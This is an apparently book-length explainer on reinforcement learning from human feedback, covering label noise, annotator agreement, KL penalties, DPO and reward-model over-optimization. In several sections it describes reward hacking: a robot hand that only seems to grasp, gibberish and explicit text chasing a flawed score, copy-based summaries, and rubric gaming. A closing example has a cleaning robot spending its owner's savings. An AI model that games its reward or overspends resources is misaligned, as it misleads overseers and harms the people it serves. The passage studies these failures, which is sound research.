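Suppose we want to find out which of two items is better, and we know that the true difference is either $\delta$ or $-\delta$. There is no default tendency. To keep the chance of a wrong answer at or below $\alpha$, the number of labels $n$ has to satisfy

$$n \geq \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

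Because attention is squared in the bound, reducing it to a tenth multiplies the number of labels required by a hundred. For a difference of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, a slightly tighter version of the bound requires at least 14 labels when attention is 1 and about 1,300 when it is 0.1, while no number of labels is enough when attention is 0.

This makes it harder to choose which comparisons to ask for. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label gives the most information about the difference between two items when people split almost evenly on them, which is a reason to ask about such pairs again. If the split comes from inattention, however, new labels are essentially random and add almost no information. It would be better to give people more time or show them the relevant evidence.

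Response times might help to identify such pairs. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known. Some people were six times as sensitive to these differences as others. The choices showed which bar was closer but gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits per choice). Response times gave more (0.035 bits), because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, both bars were in plain view, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone overlooks a difference. An owner who misses the line about the garden, for example, may well choose quickly.

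### Loops in the Chatbot Arena votes

Xing also applied the loop test to real votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, dropped the ties, and kept the pairs of models with at least 100 votes each, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Loops that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. In simulated votes that obeyed the Bradley–Terry model, chance alone produced an average of 2.5% and rarely as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

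The effect is small and somewhat fragile. After a correction for sampling noise, using a single score per model loses only about 0.0013 bits per vote. If ties count as half a win for each model, the result is no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.06). Pooling votes from different people on different prompts can also create loops, even if every voter is fully attentive.

Coding prompts had the largest excess, which fits the theory, since code takes effort to evaluate. But mathematical prompts had none, and a wrong step in a proof seems at least as easy to miss. Each subject had too few votes to settle this. The study gives fairly good evidence that one score per model doesn't quite fit the pooled votes, but little evidence that inattention is the reason.

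### Why simple, local criteria should be easier

Xing doesn't discuss simple, local criteria, but the model suggests that these are the cases where attention is likely to be both high and even. Someone who judges a single quality knows what to look for in every pair, and if the quality is also local, the evidence is in the text she is reading. Overall quality, by contrast, combines several qualities. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number. A judge can see the format at a glance but may have to look up a fact, and the quality that matters most will vary from pair to pair.

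If the inference is right, people should agree more about single qualities than about overall quality. Agreement is an imperfect test, because two people can agree by overlooking the same fault. It is also partly circular for qualities that we call simple *because* people judge them consistently. We can still use it to learn which qualities we should call simple.

The strongest support comes from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which seven people compared pairs of answers. Any two of them agreed 92% of the time on single attributes, such as which answer was more specific, but only 62% of the time on which was better overall. The researchers picked the 23 pairs by hand, 21 of them because language models disagreed about them, so the gap is probably larger than in an ordinary sample. The gap was smaller when 21 language models judged 50,013 pairs, with 88% agreement on single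 attributes and 74% on which answer was better overall.

One of these pairs suggests that disagreement can come from weighing qualities differently, as well as from inattention. Nineteen of the models compared two answers about home workouts. All of them rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better. Comparing answers on a single criterion avoids the need to weigh one quality against another.

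### Where the evidence points the other way

Several datasets show more agreement about overall quality than about specific qualities. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators rated answers on five scales. Agreement was measured with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the final data, κ was 0.79 for helpfulness, the broadest of the five, but 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence. The team had removed answers on which annotators disagreed strongly about helpfulness, which raises agreement on that scale, but agreement was higher for helpfulness than for the other two even before any filtering. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a much smaller study, people agreed 94% of the time on which answer they preferred overall and 74% of the time on clarity.

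κ can be low simply because the items are close. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators gave the same answer 97.75% of the time, yet κ was −0.01. Both chose the same option almost every time, so chance alone predicted 97.77% agreement. Something similar probably lowered the figure for coherence in HelpSteer2, where the average answer scored 3.64 out of 4. An annotator in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) found naturalness the hardest quality to judge because both replies were highly natural. A reward model loses little by treating such replies as equal.

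Other cases are harder to interpret. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people talked to two language models at once and then compared them. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. The paper suggests that the models may be equally safe, or that people may be unable to judge safety from a short chat about a topic they chose. In Xing's terms, the difference is either close or hidden, and we can't tell which from the votes. There is some reason to suspect it is hidden, because Hosking and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that human feedback under-represents factual errors and that an assertive tone biases it.

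### Visible qualities and hidden ones

How easily people can see or check a quality seems to predict their agreement about it better than whether it is a single quality. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to rank AI-generated posters, logos and other designs on nine criteria. Two designers put a random pair in the same order about 58% of the time for overall preference, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 61% for whether the requested text appeared correctly, 56% for the craft of the lettering, and 55% for colour harmony. The text and lettering criteria both concern typography, but designers could check the text against the brief, whereas they had to judge the craft. These differences are small, and each criterion had its own set of 80 prompts, but they are in the expected direction.

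*Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) comes closer to separating how complex an idea is from how plainly it is expressed. Annotators marked where recurring story elements, or motifs, appeared in the text. When the text expressed a motif simply, their agreement (κ) was 0.87 for simple motifs and 0.73 for conceptually complex ones. Agreement fell to 0.53 when the expression was complex. People could recognise a complicated idea fairly reliably if it was stated openly.

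Factual accuracy is a single quality, but it often isn't visible in the text. When two of Cao and colleagues' model judges chose different overall winners, they agreed on which answer was more accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% on which was more harmful. But they agreed 89% of the time on which answer contained more hallucination (invented material), and HelpSteer2's human annotators agreed as closely about correctness as about helpfulness.

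A single quality is easier to learn if the judge can see it without much effort, but asking about only one quality doesn't guarantee that she can.

### Qualities that only look simple

Coherence is harder to judge than it sounds. Everything needed to judge it is on the page, but the reader has to keep the whole text in mind and notice when a connection is missing. In *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018), agreement (κ) among untrained raters was only 0.06 to 0.16, depending on the type of text, and agreement among experts was 0.18 to 0.39.

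Zhu and colleagues also had their designers mark each image as having no hallucination, a minor one or a major one, and the designers agreed even less than they had on the rankings. Most of the disagreement was between "none" and "minor", and the share of images that a designer marked as "major" ranged from 3% to 26%. The designers seem to have applied different thresholds. Comparisons would largely remove this difference, because a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which of two images is worse. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts agreed more when they compared images than when they rated them, on all five qualities tested. The gain was largest for overall quality and smallest for colouring, so comparisons seem to help most when a criterion is vague.

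Clearer instructions also help annotators agree, so some of the unevenness in people's judgements comes from the question they were asked. Wang and colleagues' annotators were unsure whether coherence applied only to the latest answer or also to the earlier conversation. After the team settled such questions and removed unreliable annotators, κ for coherence rose from 0.17 to 0.39. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports that agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86, on a similar scale, after a second round of annotation with fuller guidelines.

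Even consistent judgements are of little use if the learner has no information that tracks the quality. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) collected 315 labelled comparisons of Japanese speech clips, each pair matched to an English original. It tested whether existing acoustic measurements could predict the listeners' verdicts, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to "first", "second" and "tie". A measure based on duration and loudness raised the score for timing from 19 to 55. The best measure for emotion raised the score from 19 to 36, and the best for the speaker's voice raised it from 21 to 29.

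No measurement helped with audio artefacts such as clicks and cut-offs, even though a click seems simple and local. There may have been too few informative labels. In a separate test set, listeners found no difference in artefacts in 88% of the comparisons. If the 315 labelled comparisons were similar, only about forty of them showed one clip beating the other on this quality.

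## Training a system on the learned score

Once the reward model predicts the owner's choices well enough, the birthday-card program can train on the model's scores without her. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy in many small steps to make cards that score better than expected more likely. This takes more cards than a person could judge. Ziegler and colleagues had each policy write two million texts, but their simplest tasks needed only 5,000 human judgements.

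A policy trained only to raise its score can produce nonsense that scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues showed this with a classifier in place of human judges. The classifier had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and the policy had to continue book excerpts so that the result sounded positive. It ended up continuing very different excerpts with the same string of words, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave such text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

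### A price for drifting away

Developers usually prevent this by subtracting a penalty from the score. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$, the policy then learns from the modified reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model would write this text, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy would. A text that the policy has made twice as likely loses $0.69\beta$, and one that it has made half as likely gains the same amount. Averaged over the policy's own texts, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the starting model, which gives the *KL penalty* its name. Developers choose $\beta$, which sets the price of drifting. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ that stood for a judge's reliability or attention.)

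The policy with the highest average modified reward has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To find it, multiply each text's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, then divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a story has only two possible continuations, one cheerful and one flat. The starting model writes the cheerful one 20% of the time and the flat one 80%. The cheerful one scores 1 and the flat one scores 0. With $\beta = 1$, the cheerful continuation has a weight of $0.2 \times e$, or about 0.54, and the flat one keeps its weight of 0.8, so the best policy writes the cheerful one about 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the cheerful continuation's weight is $0.2 \times e^4$, or about 10.9, and its share rises to 93%.

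The modified reward explains why the first policy stops at 40%. By then the cheerful continuation is about twice as likely as it was at the start, so the penalty subtracts 0.70 from its score and leaves 0.30. The flat continuation has become less likely, which adds 0.30 to its score. The two modified rewards are now equal, so the policy gains nothing by shifting further. Without the penalty, it would write the cheerful continuation every time. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes KL regularization as a prerequisite for a best policy that isn't degenerate in this way.

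Real text has too many possible continuations to list, so the policy has to approach this optimum by trial and error. In the experiment with the review classifier, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best achievable score for a given amount of drift. Their policy was still well below that score after two million texts, but further training closed most of the gap.

They also found that two runs with the same $\beta$ could drift by very different amounts. In some experiments they therefore set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it (by up to 2% per adjustment) when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. The target for cheerful text was 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At that divergence, the texts the trained policy wrote were, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as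 likely under that policy as under the starting model. Each continuation had 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), so this is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

### Coherence that nobody asked for

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers about style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The labels could hardly have ensured this, because when labellers judged only the starting model's continuations, nearly every candidate made some sense. Their choices therefore contained little information about whether a dull but coherent sentence is better than a cheerful but incoherent one.

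The starting model learned from an enormous amount of human text, so it gives gibberish a tiny probability. Suppose a string of gibberish is a billion billion times less likely than a plain sentence but scores 8 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the higher score multiplies the gibberish's relative probability by only about 3,000, so the trained policy will practically never write it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{80}$, a number with 35 digits, and the gibberish becomes far more likely than the sentence. The penalty for departing from the starting model therefore keeps the output coherent only if it is strong enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

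The penalty also encourages variety, but variety alone doesn't keep text coherent. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output, the policy still wrote gibberish. The penalty is also meant to keep the policy's texts similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are more likely to be right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) covers both coherence and reliable scoring by describing the starting model as a "language prior" and a "trust region".

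The cheerful policy learns from the labels which continuations people find cheerful, and it gets almost everything else about good writing from the starting model. Training on a single quality is therefore practical, because the card program's owner never has to explain grammar or birthdays. But the penalty preserves the starting model's faults as well as its strengths. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) points out that the penalty helps prevent incoherent output but also limits how far the policy can move from the starting model.

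### Training without a separate reward model

The formula for the best policy also works backwards. If we know the policy and the starting model, we can recover the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two texts written for the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the rest into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the reward model's score. The score of text A is then

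$$s_A = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\rho(A \mid x)}$$

In the two-continuation example with $\beta = 1$, the probability of the cheerful text rose from 20% to about 40%, and that of the flat one fell from 80% to about 60%. These changes imply a gap of 1 between their scores, which is the gap we started with.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy itself until these scores make people's choices as probable as possible. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate new texts during training. The KL penalty still applies implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, because the scores depend on the starting model's probabilities.

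Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on writing positive film reviews, which were scored by a sentiment classifier. DPO scored higher than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO used the classifier directly as its reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's version to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models in these tests had 6 billion parameters. DPO is much simpler to run, but Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that reinforcement learning has continued to win out over simpler alternatives, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

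### Cheerful text, vivid text and summaries

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained the same language model on two simple qualities and one complicated one, so their results are a good test of how much simplicity helps. The model was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. Lambert credits their paper with formalising many of the field's standard terms, including reward models and KL distances.

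For the simple tasks, labellers read a short excerpt from a book and four possible continuations, each about a sentence long. Depending on the task, they chose the most "positive and happy" continuation or the most vividly descriptive one. For cheerfulness, they had to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and for vividness they had to count only physical details. They also studied about 50 examples that the researchers had labelled.

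Five thousand of these four-way comparisons were enough for each task. Labellers preferred the trained model's text to the untuned model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did about equally well. Having people judge new texts as the policy changed, rather than only the untuned model's texts before training, also made no clear difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs so few labels because language models can already learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples.

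The same labelling company supplied the judges for this evaluation and for the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", since the evaluation shows that the model has learned to please those labellers but not that they were judging the right thing. The worry seems minor for cheerfulness, because readers can check the published samples, which are plainly cheerful, though somewhat monotonous. In all three sample continuations of a scene where three characters walk into a police station, the constable smiles at them.

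Human labels also worked better than a ready-made measure of nearly the same trait. In 77% of cases, labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the Amazon review classifier. The classifier had learned what counts as positive text from product reviews, and the model trained on it wrote fiction that sounded like them. In one sample, a character says, "I love this. I love this whole room."

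Summarization was much harder. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 four-way comparisons, on news articles and on Reddit posts, and had to keep collecting labels during training. On both kinds of text, labellers preferred the resulting model about 65% of the time to one trained on the same number of labels collected in advance. Each result came from a single training run, and the results were noisy. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

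Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news, but the model had mostly learned to copy from the source text. The table combines figures on copying and accuracy from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a plainer account of the same work. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 summaries of each kind.

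| How the model learned to summarise | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitating human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human comparisons | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation, then comparisons | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The model copied selectively. It opened its summary with the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hey" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues call such models "smart copiers".

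One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise false statements but none to penalise copied ones. The untuned model occasionally copied, those summaries were accurate, and training reinforced the copying. The models that paraphrased more made more errors, such as swapping people's names.

This explanation is incomplete, because labellers also preferred copied text to human-written summaries that the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the main message. They liked the first three sentences of the original even more than the trained model's summaries. OpenAI concluded that labellers wanted to work quickly and had adopted the shortcut "if the summary copies, then select it." Copying is easier to spot than accuracy is to check, so this looks like the uneven attention that Xing's model describes. The reward model learned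 the labellers' choices, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

The agreement rates are consistent with a shared shortcut, but they don't prove there was one. Two researchers choosing from four texts picked the same one 62% of the time for cheerfulness and 61% for Reddit summaries, where chance would give 25%. According to the paper's main text, they agreed with labellers only 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on summaries. An appendix gives those two figures for pairs of labellers instead, and lists agreement between a researcher and a labeller as 44% on cheerfulness and 38% on summaries. If the appendix is right, labellers agreed with each other about summaries more than they agreed with the researchers, but the margins of error are wide. Since the researchers agreed with each other about equally on both tasks, agreement among careful judges doesn't explain why cheerful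 text needed so many fewer labels.

### When the reward itself is wrong

During this work, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Normally that would also turn the KL penalty into a bonus for drifting away from natural language, and the policy would produce gibberish. But the same bug reversed the penalty's sign a second time, so it still worked as a penalty. The policy kept writing natural English while being trained toward the lowest possible score. In the worked example, with $\beta = 0.25$, this would reduce the cheerful continuation's share from 20% to less than 0.5%.

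The instructions for cheerful text had told labellers to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues describe the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad", and suggest letting any labeller stop a run, like the cord that lets Toyota workers halt a production line.

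This accident shows a risk of learning even a simple criterion well. A reward model that can identify the best text can usually identify the worst too, and flipping the sign of its score trains the policy to produce the worst. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because offensive text can be fluent.

The same code also gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a full stop in the right place, to keep continuations to whole sentences. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an outside user's attempt to train the system on tunes in a text notation that rarely uses full stops, so every tune scored −1 until the author found the rule and removed it. Training on about 7,400 ratings still brought no clear improvement, and in blind comparisons the author preferred the trained model's music in 93 of 210 cases. The author suspects there were too few ratings, which seems plausible,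 since judging a tune's overall quality is more like judging a summary than judging cheerfulness.

### Better summaries a year later

To improve the labels, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected judgements in large batches rather than continuously, and retrained the models between batches. The earlier team had recommended this because continuous collection made bad labels hard to catch before they entered training. Stiennon and colleagues also gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work.

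Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they come from choices between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50%, but the gap between labellers and researchers had closed.

The policy also started from a better model, one trained to imitate human-written summaries, and the KL penalty kept it close to that model. The models were larger, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, and the final dataset contained about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. After a correction for its longer summaries, people still preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.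 Models trained on feedback also scored higher than imitation-only models in separate ratings of coverage, accuracy and coherence, especially coverage.

In 2019, labellers preferred a Reddit post's first three sentences to its human-written summary 97% of the time, but the new labellers rated such copying poorly. This suggests that the shortcut had been a large part of the problem. For news articles, however, the new labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues checked and generally agreed with the labellers. At least for news, the earlier labellers may have preferred copying partly because the reference summaries were poor.

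The study can't show how much each change contributed, because the team changed the labelling, the model size, the starting point and the selection of posts together. The work also took thousands of hours of labelling, and training the larger policy took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. The reward model still made some errors. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. And when the team weakened the KL penalty too far, the summaries got worse even as their predicted quality rose.

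### What developers do now

RLHF is now one stage in a longer training process. In the typical sequence Lambert describes, a model first learns to imitate good answers, then learns from preferences, and then trains on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds rubrics as another source of reward, with a language model checking an answer against a written list of criteria.

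Most RLHF systems in 2026 still measure the KL distance from a starting model and penalise it, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that developers have largely gone back to a small, fixed $\beta$ instead of adjusting it to keep the distance near a target. For problems with checkable answers and for agents that use tools, many have dropped the penalty altogether, including the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In Lambert's work on agents, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version left it out.

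This can work partly because a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model. The owner of the birthday cards has no such program. Her reward model is only a guess about one quality, and she still needs the starting model to supply the others.

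## What happens when the learned score is pursued hard

Training on the owner's reward model can go wrong in two ways. The model may give a card a high score for something other than warmth, such as a row of exclamation marks, in which case better labels or a better model would help. Or the score may accurately measure warmth but miss other things she cares about. The warmest card she has ever read could also be four pages long and full of invented memories.

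### A hand in front of the camera

An early example of a poor copy comes from the same project as the backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects while people judged its behaviour on video. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Training reinforces whatever earns approval, so the robot could learn this without any plan to deceive. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

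The reward model may have predicted the judges' verdicts perfectly, but those verdicts were wrong. Although whether a hand is holding an object is about as simple as a quality can be, the judges couldn't see it from the camera's angle, and more verdicts from the same camera would have repeated the mistake.

### How the true score rises and then falls

A reward model can also make mistakes even when the judges don't. Training a policy too hard on the model's score then leads to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse. Measuring this requires accurate judgements of many policies at many stages of training, which are expensive to collect from people.

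Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a model in place of the people. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, defined the truth. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always preferring the answer it scored higher.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. They served as *proxies* for the gold model.
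3. The researchers optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and used the gold model to grade the results.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one to keep. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these formulas closely:

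$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the harm builds up. Both are fitted separately for each method. As an invented example, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. By $d = 5$ the gain has fallen to zero. The proxy score keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect this decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

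Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size and only $\beta$ fell as they grew, so the gold score mainly peaked later with larger proxies. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimization, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

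The KL penalty kept the policy from drifting as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect was like ending the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

These results are a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random error in the proxy can't fully explain them. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Half of any gain in the proxy's score is real and half is noise, so the policy improves by less than the gain in the proxy's score, but it never gets worse.

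Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from out-of-distribution answers, which are unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, far beyond the point where length helps.

This suggests collecting new labels as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the Pong agent that never tried to score. According to the formula, refitting the proxy $k$ times at equal distances along the way adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, assuming the coefficients stay the same from round to round and the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption.

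The experiment treats the gold model as right by definition, so it could not have shown failures that come from a gap between the labels and what people really want, such as the hand in front of the camera.

### Newer measurements

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality.

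Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that the average gain in true score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true scores among possible answers and $p$ is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers and contain no information about the rest. Training can therefore do no better than find the best of those $2M$, and the best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

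The formula suggests that the KL budget, which limits how far to optimise, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of drift. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. The tests involved selecting or reweighting existing answers, and nobody has yet checked the law with human labels or a trained policy.

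Keeping the KL divergence small does not give much protection if the score is wrong from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a flawed reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

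### Newer remedies

One remedy is to rely less on the reward model's scores where a small change to the model would reverse their effect on training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy generates several texts for a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A scoring error therefore does the most damage when it puts a text on the wrong side of the average. The method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move each text across the average. If a small change would be enough, the text gets little or even negative weight in training.

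In the smallest test on Reddit summaries, a gold model scored the new method's summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time. The figure was 21% for ordinary training and 6% for a method that used three reward models and penalised disagreement. The new method came first in five of six settings, but with a larger model its lead over ordinary training shrank to one point, 91% to 90%. It also still needed a KL penalty. When the researchers made the penalty very small, the gold score collapsed with or without the new method. They tuned every method using the gold model's scores. To do the same tuning without a gold model, a developer would have to pay people to judge many trained policies.

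Planning for the worst plausible reward can be too cautious. In experiments reported in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method that does this reached a lower peak in true quality than plain PPO.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a checker that misapplies a rubric and a rubric that is incomplete. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a language model to check each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models later checked the same answers. With a weak checker, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. With a strong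 checker, the share didn't grow and stayed between 15% and 28%.

The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without using stronger models. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability that the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. With the weak checker, this probability stopped improving at about the point where real progress stopped, even though the training reward kept rising.

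The strong checker made the score match the rubric much more closely. Even so, strong judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't see it preferred the untrained one. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric had mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

### A perfect copy of an incomplete criterion

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this kind of omission becomes disastrous. In its model, a state of the world consists of $L$ attributes, and its total value to people, $U$, rises with each one. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a score that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others. It keeps changing the world until the score is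 as high as the resources allow.

If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its floor. If one of them were still above its floor, the robot could give up a little of it, spend the freed resources on something that counts, and raise the score further. This may be harmless if the floors are tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it isn't:

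- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level $u$, the set of possible states with a value of at least $u$ is compact.)
- At least one attribute missing from the score has a low enough floor.

Then for any level of value, however low, a low enough floor guarantees that optimising the score eventually pushes total value below that level. This holds for every incomplete score of this kind and every route the robot might take. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It holds whenever values and resource use add up across attributes, the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and the resources needed for a further unit never become negligible.

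For example, suppose a household robot has access to its owner's bank account, and its score measures only how clean the house is, $a$. The owner also cares about her savings, $b$, measured in thousands of pounds. Every £1,000 spent on cleaning raises $a$ by 1 and lowers $b$ by 1, and $a + b$ can't exceed 4. Let the total value be $U = -e^{-a} - e^{-b}$, so each further unit of either is worth less than the last.

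| Cleanliness (the robot's score) | Savings | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.02 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.02 |
| 6 | −2 | −7.39 |
| 8 | −4 | −54.60 |

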